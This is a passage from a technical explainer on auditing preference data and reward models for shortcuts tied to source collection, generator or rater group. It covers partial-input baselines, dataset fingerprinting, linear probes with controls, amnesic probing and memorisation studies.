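C is the most worrying case for a pooled reward model. A classifier trained on A gets only 33% on C, which means much of what wins in A loses in C. As in the earlier length example, a reward model trained on both would gain from recognising which collection a comparison came from. How easily it can do so has to be measured separately.

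The classifier trained on D does extremely well on D and no better than chance on the other collections. This could happen if one chatbot wrote most of D's chosen responses and often used a phrase that the other collections lack. It could also happen if D covers a specialised subject where good answers use their own vocabulary. Reading the words with the largest weights will often show which explanation is right, since "I hope this helps" would suggest a chatbot's habit and "boundary condition" would suggest a specialised subject.

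The classifier detects no usable pattern in collection E. The collection may have no artifacts, or it may have some that word counts can't capture.

The published tests on inference data mostly cover the diagonal of this table. Poliak and colleagues, for instance, trained and tested on each dataset separately. The other cells, which involve training on one collection and testing on another, matter more for preference data because developers pool so many collections.

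Real preference datasets contain reversals like the one between A and C. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for them without deciding in advance which cues to test. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks text representations into features that people can often name, and measured which features predicted the preferred response in seven datasets. Reddit users tended to prefer jokes and informality, while raters in HH-RLHF and PRISM tended to dislike them. Users of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) tended to vote against refusals.

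The Reddit result matters for the pool that Dong and colleagues assembled, because it contains both Reddit comments and HH-RLHF. A joke will probably count in a response's favor in the Reddit data and against it in HH-RLHF. This difference may be partly reasonable, since a joke can suit a Reddit thread but not a conversation with an assistant.

### Reward models trained on the openings of responses

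Withholding the end of each response is another way to limit the input. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut both responses in every pair to the same percentage of their original length and trained reward models on what was left. They used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model as the base and tested the results on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons for reward models.

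The reward model scored 75.85% when trained on the full responses in Skywork 80K and 76.35% when trained on only the first 40% of each response. It still scored 69.92% when trained on only the first quarter. The last 60% of each response therefore added nothing to the overall score.

However, accuracy changed much more in some categories than it did overall. With the 40% cut, it fell from 81% to 70% on ordinary chat and rose from 70% to 81% on reasoning. Reasoning accuracy also changed erratically as the cuts got deeper, going from 70% to 78%, 81%, 71% and then 75%. Much of this could be chance variation between training runs, so the half-point overall gain is weak evidence of an improvement.

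Results on the other datasets were mixed. On UltraFeedback, the 40% cut lowered the score from 73.9% to 71.9%, and keeping only a quarter of each response lowered it to 63.6%. On a third dataset, keeping half of each response raised the score from 66.0% to 72.2%, mostly because the reasoning score rose from 60% to 84%.

A strong signal in the opening isn't necessarily an artifact. Qi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Each response answers in its first sentence, so a good judge could stop reading there. A refusal is also usually obvious from its first few words. But a chatbot's stock opening would remain after truncation too, so the signal could still be an artifact.

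Differences in length would also survive the cut, because Qi and colleagues kept a percentage of each response instead of a fixed number of words. They also left the prompt in place. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model can do about as well on RewardBench without most of the text in Skywork 80K, but it doesn't identify which cues the model used. Another version of *Shallow Preference Signals* reports that the signal is also concentrated early in responses written by people, so it isn't only caused by how language models generate text.

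### Automatic searches for cues

Length and word counts are easy to test, but an auditor might not think of every cue. Ravuru and Srivastava automated the search for cues. They showed GPT-4o batches of examples without the labels and asked it to propose surface patterns, each written as a line of Python that returns true or false. For example, a line might test whether a response has more than three bullet points. A second language model checked that the code matched its description.

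They then tested every pattern on the data. To pass, a pattern had to predict the label in one part of the data and again in a part they had set aside. They also adjusted for the number of patterns tested, because about five of 95 useless patterns would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck.

Most of their work concerned inference and toxicity, but they also searched RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark for reward models. They report the strength of each pattern as an odds ratio, which is the odds that a response with the pattern has a given label divided by the odds for a response without it. The table converts some of these to percentages. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from the odds ratio.

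| Part of RewardBench 2 | Pattern | Chosen when present | Chosen when absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Apologetic language | 89% | 24% |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | 86% | 21% |
| Factuality | Section headings | 47% | 24% |
| Focus | More than 300 words | 18% | 58% |
| Focus | "In summary," | 8% | 30% |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | 16% | 28% |

The largest odds ratio, 161, was in the safety part, for responses that contain a refusal phrase when the prompt asks for personal information. To the two decimal places reported, all of these responses were chosen ones. The exact size of the ratio therefore means little, because its denominator is close to zero.

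This combination is also a doubtful example of an artifact, because refusing to reveal someone's personal information is often right and the pattern depends partly on the prompt. The result for apologies alone, with an odds ratio of 25.5, is more suspicious. A model can decline politely without apologising, or apologise for something else. A reward model that simply rewarded the word "sorry" would score higher on this part of the benchmark than it should.

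The search cannot reliably separate artifacts from quality. In the part called Ties, where questions have several correct answers, it flagged the names of the school houses in Harry Potter as predictors of a chosen response. Ravuru and Srivastava call this topic-specific noise, but the names may be correct answers to a question about Harry Potter. Someone still has to read the list of patterns and decide which should matter.

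They also didn't test any reward models on these patterns. Their experiment with film reviews suggests that a model may not use every cue the search finds. Words such as "awful" and "superb" predicted the sentiment label well, but editing out the patterns had no reliable effect on BERT's predictions.

### How the choice of generators shapes a benchmark

A team can unintentionally create a strong link between which model wrote a response and whether it is labeled chosen or rejected. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for judging long answers, with responses from more than 15 proprietary and open models. For most tasks, GPT-4o scored the responses, and a Gemini model then checked that each chosen response was clearly better than three rejected ones.

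Weak models rarely write an answer that beats three others, so a large share of the chosen responses came from proprietary models, while the rejected ones came mostly from smaller models. A reward model could do well on such a benchmark by recognising either better answers or the style of the leading chatbots, and its overall accuracy wouldn't show which it was doing.

The chosen responses are also longer, by amounts that vary widely across tasks. They average 44% more tokens than the rejected ones for question answering, 55% more for answers based on retrieved documents, and 33% more for both chat and writing. The difference is only 5% for mathematical reasoning, the one task in which Huang and colleagues chose the winner by checking whether the solution was correct instead of asking an AI judge.

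We would expect that contrast if the judges preferred longer answers simply for their length. Huang and colleagues caution against that conclusion, because more detail often makes long-form writing more useful but matters less in a mathematical solution. Comparing answers of similar length from a strong and a weak model would help separate these explanations.

Although the benchmark is used for testing and not training, its make-up can hide a fault in a reward model. If the model has learned from its training data to favour answers from proprietary chatbots, a benchmark with the same tilt will give it a higher score for doing so. Partial-input baselines are therefore worth running on the test data.

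### When the simple cues find nothing

HH-RLHF looks much cleaner. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) compared its chosen and rejected responses on several cues. The chosen responses averaged only 16 characters longer, or about three words. Sentiment and politeness had almost no correlation with the label (0.017 and −0.007). Chosen and rejected responses both had refusal rates of 72–73%.

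The refusal figure is surprisingly high for a collection that is largely about being helpful, and it may be less informative than it looks. HH-RLHF stores each response together with the conversation before it, and the average lengths that Oprea and Bâra report, about 950 characters, seem to cover whole conversations. If they counted refusals the same way, the rates would be similar whatever the raters preferred, because the two versions of a conversation differ only in the final reply. The average difference in length doesn't have this problem, because the shared text cancels out.

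Averages over the whole collection can also hide a cue that predicts the chosen response in one part and the rejected response in another. If refusals usually lose in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and win in the harmlessness part, they could be equally common among chosen and rejected responses overall. Tanwar and Atanasova's results make this plausible, so an auditor should run the baselines on each part separately.

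Oprea and Bâra found that weak cues could help when combined. They gave reward models four extra numbers for each response: its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. The best model's accuracy rose from 72% to 83% with all four, and to 75% with length alone. These gains are strange because the model could already read the text the numbers came from, and length barely differs between chosen and rejected responses. Oprea and Bâra suggest that the cues interact, so that each one matters only in certain contexts. Without repeated runs, it's hard to know how much of the gain is real.

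In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) had already warned that a failed baseline doesn't prove the data is clean. They built datasets with an obvious pattern that involved both parts of the input, so no classifier given only one part could find it. In SNLI, a real dataset, they gave a hypothesis-only classifier a few trivial patterns from the premise, and it solved 15% of the examples that researchers had considered hard.

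In preference data such as WildGuardMix, the right response is a refusal when the prompt is harmful but not when it is benign. A reward model trained on such data could learn to prefer a refusal whenever the prompt contains "kill", which might work on most of the training pairs but fail on a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. To catch this, the auditor has to test simple features of the prompt and response together, for instance by adding "the prompt contains this word and the response is a refusal" to the word-count classifier.

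Even then, a negative result depends on which patterns someone thought to include. In the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instruction following, Ravuru and Srivastava tried 95 patterns and none passed. As they point out, the data may contain no surface signal, or one that their patterns can't express.

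## Measuring how recognisable the sources are

The more easily a reward model can tell apart opposing collections, such as A and C in the cross-source table, the more it could gain from them. An auditor can estimate how easy they are to tell apart with a dataset classification experiment, by mixing examples from several datasets, training a classifier to name the dataset each one came from, and testing it on new examples. If the datasets were interchangeable, the classifier would do no better than guessing.

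### From images to web text

Torralba and Efros introduced the experiment in 2011 as "Name That Dataset", and found that classifiers could identify which of the datasets of the time an image came from with high accuracy. Researchers then spent a decade building larger and more varied datasets. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment on three of these, with a million training images from each. Their network identified the right dataset 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing.

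One of their follow-up tests is directly relevant to reward models. They trained a network on the pooled images without dataset labels, froze it, and then trained a single linear layer on top to identify each image's dataset. The layer reached about 78% accuracy, so the frozen network already represented differences between the datasets, although it hadn't been trained to distinguish them.

*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) repeated the experiment with text from C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, three datasets for training language models. All three come from the same public archive of web pages, and their creators removed duplicates and junk in similar ways. A 160-million-parameter language model, fine-tuned as a classifier, still identified the right dataset for 74.8% of new texts, compared with 33.3%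 by chance.

People find it much harder than classifiers do to tell which dataset a text came from. Two machine learning researchers studied examples from C4 and FineWeb, then sorted 100 unlabelled texts by source. They averaged 63% accuracy, while the classifier scored 88% on the same task. The sample is tiny, but the gap is wide enough that an auditor shouldn't expect to identify a source by reading a few examples.

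To find out which cues revealed the source, Mansour and Heckel used GPT-4o mini to rewrite the texts from C4 and FineWeb, then trained a new classifier on each rewritten version.

| Version of the texts | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten sentence by sentence, keeping the format | 83.2% |
| Rewritten more freely | 79.5% |
| Rewritten freely, with formatting only where needed | 66.0% |
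| Original wording, with formatting stripped out | 72.4% |
| Word counts only | 63.5% |

Formatting seems to matter most. Removing it caused a 15-point drop, and among the rewrites, the drop was largest when the instructions discouraged formatting. Formatting differences can come from the software that prepared the data. In DCLM-Baseline, another web dataset, the text extraction tool often put a blank line between sentences, which makes the dataset's texts particularly easy to recognise.

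No single cue explains the result. Without formatting, a classifier can still use the wording and the subject matter, and accuracy stayed near 80% even after a fairly free rewrite. Classifiers based on word counts did poorly here, so an auditor who used only word counts would badly underestimate how recognisable these datasets are.

Each row has its own classifier, so the table shows how much information about the source remains in each version of the text. It doesn't show which cues the original classifier used. The same problem comes up with reward models.

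### Telling conversation datasets apart

*Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) uses data closer to preference pairs than web pages are. It covers seven datasets of conversations with chatbots, including two preference collections, HH-RLHF and a set of Chatbot Arena votes from 2025. Suh and Chang hid the chatbot's replies and deleted obvious giveaways, such as the placeholders that replace people's names in one dataset. They then ran the users' messages through a frozen 7-billion-parameter language model and trained a linear classifier on its activations.

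The classifier identified the right dataset 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. HH-RLHF was the easiest to recognise. When Suh and Chang compared only HH-RLHF and the Arena votes, the classifier was right 96.5% of the time.

The earlier worked example with opposite length preferences assumed that a reward model could tell two collections apart 95% of the time. That looks realistic, since Suh and Chang's classifier did slightly better using only the users' side of the conversation. However, they trained it with the dataset names as labels. A reward model never gets those names, and will learn to separate the collections only as far as doing so helps it predict the preferred response.

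In a test with three of the datasets, showing the chatbot's replies raised accuracy from 72.5% to 94.2%. Part of this rise probably came from differences between the chatbots, since each dataset used a different set of them.

Differences in topic explained surprisingly little of how recognisable the datasets were. Suh and Chang selected subsets of three datasets so that each pair of datasets had the same mix of topics, tasks, follow-up requests and message lengths. Matching lowered two-way accuracy by only 3 to 6 points, to between 75% and 83%. The study used only nine broad topic categories, so finer differences in subject matter could account for some of the remaining accuracy.

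### Telling generators apart

Generators are even easier to recognise than collections. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same kinds of prompts to 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, and trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each. The classifier correctly identified the chatbot behind 97.1% of new responses, compared with 20% by chance.

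Word choice accounts for much more of the classifier's accuracy here than it did for web datasets. Accuracy was still 88.9% after Sun and colleagues removed the punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words. ChatGPT often opened with "certainly", while Claude was more likely to write "according to the text". A classifier reached 73.1% from formatting alone, with every word replaced by a marker and only headings, lists, bold type and similar elements left in place.

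Paraphrasing didn't hide the source of a response well. After another language model had paraphrased the responses, a classifier trained on the paraphrases still identified the source with 91.4% accuracy. Translating the responses into Chinese gave 91.8%. Only summarising each response in one paragraph made a large difference, and accuracy was still 58.1%. Some of the signal must therefore lie in what the chatbots include.

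Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, looked for the origin of these habits. A classifier could tell six publicly available models apart 85.0% of the time (chance is 16.7%), which is unsurprising because their developers trained them on different data. The researchers then trained their own models on identical data. Accuracy was 55.6% for three models of different sizes (chance is 33.3%). It was still above chance, at 46.1%, for three models of the same size that differed only in the random seed.

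Responses from the same model are much harder to tell apart. When Sun and colleagues varied only how a model sampled its words, accuracy at telling any two settings apart never exceeded 59.6%, where chance is 50%. So generator habits should do little to distinguish the two responses in a Magpie pair, since both come from the same model.

A model can also pick up another model's style. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model on responses from Llama and another on responses from Gemma. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. If a reward model favours a certain chatbot's style, a policy first trained to imitate that chatbot may therefore get higher rewards from the start.

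*IsoVRBench* (2026) measured how much a reward model could gain by recognising generators. It studied video, where developers also train reward models on people's choices between two outputs. It tested a rule that ignores the videos and picks whichever generator usually beats the other. The rule matched people's choices 74.1% to 78.2% of the time on three benchmarks, beating VideoReward, an established reward model, on all three. Some generators really do make better videos, so the rule's success isn't evidence of an artifact, but it does show that a reward model could reach those scores just by recognising generators.

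### A source probe for a reward model

These experiments show that the text contains plenty of information about its source. To find out whether the reward model represents that information internally, the auditor can train a source probe on the model's activations, the lists of numbers each layer computes.

No published study appears to have predicted a comparison's source collection from the activations of a text reward model. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) looked inside such a model for different kinds of preference, not for sources. In video, *CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that generated clips became almost linearly separable from real ones after the generator was trained against a fixed reward model. This training pushed the generated clips away from the real ones, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary training data. The procedure below is therefore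 a proposal that combines methods that have worked on other models.

1. Take equal numbers of pairs from each collection. Remove duplicates and obvious markers, and split the data by prompt, as for the partial-input baselines.
2. Run each prompt and response through the reward model. At several layers, save the activations at the final token, where the score is computed, and the average over the tokens of the response.
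3. Train a linear classifier to name the source from the activations of a single response. Do this separately for collection, generator and rater group.
4. Train further classifiers on the difference between the activations of the two responses in a pair.
5. Repeat everything on the language model that the reward model started from.

The second step leaves out the prompt's tokens because both responses share them. *Grounding Probes* (2026) does the same when looking for made-up claims in responses that draw on the same passage. Some information about the prompt remains, since a language model's activations for a response also reflect the text before it. Suh and Chang tried four layers and chose the best one on validation data. An auditor should report results for the other layers too, because information that is easy to read halfway through the network may be gone by the last layer.

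The fourth step uses the difference between the two responses because this removes whatever they share, as the training loss does. When the sources are generators, the auditor can shuffle the order of the responses and try to predict which of two chatbots wrote the first one. Both responses answer the same prompt, so taking the difference removes much of the topic.

To test whether collections are recognisable, the auditor should always subtract the reward model's representation of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. If the order were random, the differences would average out to zero in every collection, and a linear probe couldn't tell the collections apart. If the probe can identify the collection when the order is fixed, the difference between the model's representations of chosen and rejected responses varies by collection. We'd expect this if longer responses win in one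 collection and shorter ones in another.

The last step gives a baseline. A source probe will probably succeed on almost any reward model, since Suh and Chang's classifier worked on a language model that nobody had trained to judge responses. An increase in the probe's accuracy over the starting model is more informative than success alone, because it would suggest that preference training made the source easier to identify.

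### Controls for the probe

A probe can also score well because it is powerful enough to learn almost anything. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by training probes on a real task and a control task. The real task was to predict a word's part of speech from a language model's activations. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the labels.

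A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, which has meaningless labels. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural network. The neural network learned meaningless labels almost as well as real ones, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

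Their control doesn't transfer directly to sources because it relies on words recurring in the test data, whereas a careful auditor tests on new prompts. If the auditor shuffled the source labels at random, nearly any probe would perform no better than chance on those prompts, so a complete shuffle mainly helps detect leaks between training and test data.

Shuffling labels within groups is more useful. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels only among activations from the same position in a chain of reasoning. An auditor could likewise shuffle the source labels only among responses on the same topic. This leaves the topic exactly as predictive of the source as before, while removing any other link between a response and its source.

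Suppose half the responses in a pool are about coding. Collection A supplied 80% of those, and collection B supplied 80% of the rest. A probe that uses only the topic will identify the right collection 80% of the time, and will still score about 80% after the shuffle. If a probe scores 84% on the real labels, only about four points come from anything besides the topic.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random labels in Hewitt and Liang's control may produce a trivial task that looks nothing like language. This objection is weaker against shuffling labels within topics, because the labels keep their real relationship to the subject matter.

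The auditor can also match the collections on topic before training the probe, as Suh and Chang did. Unlike the shuffle, matching discards some of the data, but it gives a score that is easier to interpret. With either method, the result depends on how finely the auditor divides the topics.

A source probe needs a separate control for length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicted whether a language model's code would work, and used regression to remove the linear effect of prompt length from every activation. It also reported how well prompt length alone predicted whether the code would work. A source probe could handle response length the same way.

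### Information present and information used

Even if the probe passes all these controls and correctly identifies the collection 95% of the time, the reward model might not use that information when it scores a response.

This is easiest to see at the last layer. In a reward model like the one Dong and colleagues trained, the score is a weighted sum of the final activations:

r = w · h

In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, h is a list of 4,096 numbers. The score depends only on how far h extends in the direction w. A probe can use any of the other directions, so it may identify the source perfectly from information that has no effect on the score.

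Removing information and checking whether a model's behaviour changes is a better test of whether the model uses it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, an early language model that predicts missing words. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's activations, then deleted the directions the probe used. They repeated this on what was left until no linear probe could beat always guessing the most common label. Finally, they checked how well BERT could still predict words.

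Deleting anything can do damage, so they also deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT's accuracy was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | BERT's accuracy without the property | BERT's accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Where a phrase starts | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

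Elazar and colleagues tested six properties and found almost no relationship between how accurately a probe could detect a property and how much deleting it reduced the model's performance. For example, a probe could detect the start of a phrase quite well, but deleting that information did not reduce performance at all.

Deleting a single direction u of length 1 from a reward model's activations h changes them to h − (u · h)u, which lowers the score by (w · u)(u · h). Suppose w · u is 0.5, and u · h is 3 for one response and 1 for the other. The scores fall by 1.5 and 0.5, so the gap between them changes by 1.0, which could easily reverse the model's choice. If u · h were 3 for both responses, both scores would fall by 1.5 and the choice would stay the same. The auditor should therefore check the gap between the two scores in each pair as well as the scores themselves.

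Deleting directions only at the last layer would miss some shortcuts. A reward model that scores long responses higher in one collection and short ones higher in another has to identify the collection before it can score length. By the last layer, it may have already combined the collection's identity with the response's length. The auditor should also delete the collection's directions at earlier layers, let the rest of the network run as usual, and measure accuracy on each collection separately. Elazar and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their phrase result, in which BERT may have used the information before the layer they edited.

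If deleting the directions that identify the source lowers accuracy on the familiar collections much more than deleting random directions does, the reward model was probably using information in them. Those directions may also carry information about quality, for example if GPT-4's responses are both distinctive and better than the others. Deleting the directions that identify GPT-4 would then remove both kinds of information.

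Elazar and colleagues also checked whether the deletion had removed anything else, by giving BERT the correct value of the deleted property as an extra input and retraining its final prediction step. Accuracy recovered in most cases, which suggests that the drop came mainly from removing the property itself. The auditor could do the same with a reward model by supplying the name of the generator and retraining the layer that computes the score. If accuracy stayed low, the deletion had probably removed something else that the model needed.

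The test becomes less informative as the number of deleted directions grows. To remove one grammatical property with 41 possible values, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but it also fell to 12.3% when they deleted random directions instead. An auditor with dozens of generators could have the same problem, and would do better to test them two at a time. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, so a reward model might still recover the source nonlinearly from the remaining activations.

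## Testing whether a trained reward model scores by source

A source probe can show that a reward model's activations contain information about the source, but the policy learns from the scores. An auditor can test the scores without looking inside the network. In the most detailed study of this kind, Verhoeven and colleagues compared reward models that had trained on a given pair with otherwise similar models that hadn't.

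### Measuring memorisation pair by pair

The Bradley-Terry formula turns a reward model's two scores into a probability that the chosen response wins. For each pair, Verhoeven and colleagues averaged this probability over the reward models that had trained on the pair, and again over those that hadn't. They call the difference counterfactual memorisation:

memorisation = average P(chosen wins) after training on the pair − average P(chosen wins) with the pair held out

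Suppose a terse answer from a weak chatbot beat a long answer from a popular one. Models trained on this pair give the terse answer an average probability of 0.95, while models trained without the pair give it 0.35. The memorisation is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. Since 0.35 is below 0.5, the models trained without the pair would usually have picked the wrong winner.

A low memorisation value is ambiguous. If the two averages are 0.95 and 0.90, the pair follows a pattern that the models learned from other pairs. If they are 0.40 and 0.35, the models got the pair wrong even after training on it. Memorisation is 0.05 in both cases, so the researchers analysed the two averages as well as their difference.

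They trained 25 reward models on PRISM, which has about 58,000 pairs, and another 25 on the English part of Community Alignment, which has about 137,000. For each pair, five of the 25 models never trained on it or on any other pair from the same person. Otherwise, a model could have learned that person's tastes from their other comparisons, and the held-out pairs wouldn't have been a fair test.

The reward models were small, with 1 billion parameters, and started from Llama 3.2. Accuracy on new pairs peaked after one pass through the training data, but the researchers trained each model for three passes because they wanted to study memorisation. The extra passes lowered accuracy from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. A developer who stopped after one pass would probably see less memorisation. But the researchers also updated only about 2% of each model's parameters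 to save computing power, and earlier work suggests that this reduces memorisation.

Most pairs got a high probability whether or not the models had trained on them, and pairs with high memorisation were rare.

### What the attribution values mean

To find out what the memorised pairs had in common, Verhoeven and colleagues described every response with 84 features, including its length, politeness and emotional tone, and whether it refused the request. They added what the datasets recorded about each pair, such as which chatbot wrote each response and the rater's age and education. They then trained a small neural network to predict from these features how much each pair was memorised, and did the same for the two averages.

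On new pairs, these features explained 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and about a third in Community Alignment. They explained more of the variation in the two averages, between 38% and 63%.

The researchers used SHAP values to measure how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Suppose the average predicted memorisation is 0.10 and the prediction for one pair is 0.40. SHAP divides the extra 0.30 among the features. It might attribute 0.20 to the chatbots that wrote the responses, 0.15 to the shortness of the chosen response, and −0.05 to everything else. A feature's share is the change in the prediction when its value is revealed, averaged over the different orders in which the features could be revealed.

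The average absolute value of these shares over all pairs measures how much a group of features matters. The table shows the main groups for PRISM. The values are on the regression's own scale, so only their relative sizes are meaningful.

| Group of features | Performance on pairs in training | Performance on held-out pairs | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which chatbots wrote the responses | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
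| How strongly the rater preferred the chosen response | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusals and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| The rater's background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

### Generators in PRISM

Generator identity has the largest attribution in every column. As the first section described, the reward models had to memorise the cases where a usually favoured generator lost.

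This result is less decisive than it looks in the table. When Verhoeven and colleagues ran the regression on the generators' identities alone, it explained only 2% of the variation in memorisation, compared with 21% for the strength of the rater's preference alone. A feature that matters mainly in combination with others can have a small effect alone but a large attribution when the others are included. For example, the identity of the losing chatbot may matter more when its answer was also the longer one. Attributions can also be unreliable when features overlap, as a chatbot's identity and its typical length do.

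People also preferred some chatbots to others. The researchers ranked the 21 chatbots by their average scores from people and from the reward models. The rank correlations were 0.81 to 0.85, which means that people and reward models put more than 90% of chatbot pairs in the same order. Much of the reward models' preference for certain chatbots could therefore be an accurate estimate of which ones people like.

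The reward models may have scored by source more rigidly than people did. The researchers also ranked the chatbots once by the scores of their winning responses and once by the scores of their losing ones. The two rankings based on people's scores agreed on about 85% of chatbot pairs, and the two based on the reward models' scores agreed on 90%. We'd expect this if the reward models gave each chatbot's style a fixed bonus, but noise in individual human ratings would also make people's two rankings agree less.

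In later turns of a PRISM conversation, the same chatbot writes both responses. The reward models did substantially worse on these pairs, even after training on them, perhaps because two responses from one chatbot are harder to tell apart. This may be the most worrying result for RLHF, because during training the reward model only compares responses from the same policy. An auditor should therefore report accuracy on same-generator pairs separately. Overall accuracy could make a reward model look more useful for training than it is if it includes many pairs that match a strong chatbot against a weak one.

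### The second recruitment wave in Community Alignment

One model wrote all the responses in Community Alignment, so there could be no generator effect. The raters' background had the second-largest attribution for memorisation, after the strength of preference. As the first section reported, most of that attribution came from raters with at most a secondary education, almost all of whom joined in a second wave of recruitment.

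The effects of education and recruitment wave are very hard to separate. About 13% of participants joined in the second wave, and nearly all of them had at most a secondary education. Only about 2% of participants had that level of education and joined in the first wave. If the reward models also did badly on this group, education would be the better explanation, but the group is probably too small to settle the question.

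The reward models never received information about education or recruitment, so they could only have inferred it from the prompts and from which responses won. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore describe the models as memorising a trait of the users indirectly. A simpler reading is that these people were a minority of the data with somewhat different preferences, and the reward models mostly learned what the majority liked. The models would then do worse on the minority's pairs until they trained on them, even if they couldn't identify who had written a prompt. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by testing whether a source probe picks out second-wave prompts, and whether the scores change when it does.

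### Rules that the models over-apply to new pairs

Length and complexity mattered more than twice as much for performance on held-out PRISM pairs as on training pairs (0.36 and 0.15). The reward models probably learned a general rule that longer, more complex responses win. This rule would cause fewer errors on training pairs because the models could also memorize the exceptions, whereas they had little other learned information to use on held-out pairs.

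The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to look for common features of the most heavily memorised PRISM pairs. They found that the chosen responses were unusually brief, sometimes a single word. A short answer is sometimes right, but the models had to learn these exceptions case by case.

The same pattern held for compliance. The reward models readily predicted that a response that did what the user asked would beat one that didn't, but they had to memorise many of the pairs in which a disclaimer or a comment about being an AI won. They also had to memorise the cases where someone preferred a response in a language other than English. That preference may have been right for the person who asked, but only about 1% of pairs differed in language this way, so the models had few examples to learn from.

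The strength of the rater's preference, by contrast, strongly predicted performance on training pairs but barely predicted performance on held-out ones. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models waste memorisation on easy pairs, where one response is clearly better, when they should use it for difficult ones. In PRISM, part of this effect was built into the training, because the loss required a wider gap between the scores when a rater had a stronger preference. The effect also appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss had no such term, but there the researchers had to estimate the strength of preference from prompts that several people had answered.

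### How far the study reaches

The regression finds only associations. The estimates for individual pairs are also noisy because each held-out average comes from only five models. If the models' probabilities for a pair typically differ by 0.2 from their average, the average of five will be off by about 0.09. This noise matters little for trends across tens of thousands of pairs, but an auditor shouldn't rely much on a single pair's value.

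The researchers repeated the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, using fewer training runs, to check whether the results depend on model size. Memorisation was slightly higher, and performance on held-out pairs hardly improved. The same groups of features mattered most. This is some evidence that the results don't depend on size, but reward models with 8 billion parameters or more are common, and the researchers don't claim that their results extend above 10 billion.

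They also trained on one collection at a time, so the study provides evidence about generators and rater groups but not about whether a reward model trained on pooled collections applies different scoring rules to different collections. Each model was tested on new people but had trained on responses from all 21 chatbots, so the experiment can't show how it would score responses from an unfamiliar chatbot.

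### Holding out a whole source

Verhoeven and colleagues recommend that benchmarks hold out particular user groups or generators. An auditor can do this by training one reward model with a source and another without it. For a fair comparison, both should train on the same number of pairs, with pairs from other sources replacing those removed.

A change in overall accuracy is hard to interpret, because data from a source can teach a reward model something useful as well as a shortcut. Splitting the test pairs by whether that source's answer won or lost makes the two easier to distinguish. In the invented example below, a generator, G, wins 70% of its comparisons.

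| Training data | Accuracy when G won | Accuracy when G lost | Accuracy on all of G's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without G | 70% | 65% | 68.5% |
| With G | 85% | 40% | 71.5% |

Training on G's responses raised the reward model's overall accuracy by three points. The model got better at recognising G's wins but much worse at recognising G's losses, so it has learned that G usually wins. If it had learned to judge G's responses better, we'd expect accuracy to rise in both columns.

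The same split works for collections and rater groups. For a collection where longer responses usually win, for instance, the auditor would compare the reward model's accuracy on pairs the longer response won with its accuracy on pairs the shorter response won. For generators, it is safer to hold out a whole family, since a reward model trained on one chatbot version's responses may already favour the style of the next version.

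This test requires training new reward models. An auditor who has only a finished model can't do that and instead needs an outside standard for how good each source's responses are.

### Comparing scores with Chatbot Arena ratings

Zhu and colleagues used Chatbot Arena ratings as that standard. They scored 24 chatbots' responses to the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for comparing chatbots. The version of Gemma 2 that stood out, Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, was tuned on preference data with a method called SimPO. Several reward models scored it much higher than GPT-4o mini, even though its Arena rating was lower (1,216 versus 1,272).

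Arena ratings work like chess ratings, so the gap between two of them implies how often each chatbot should win:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

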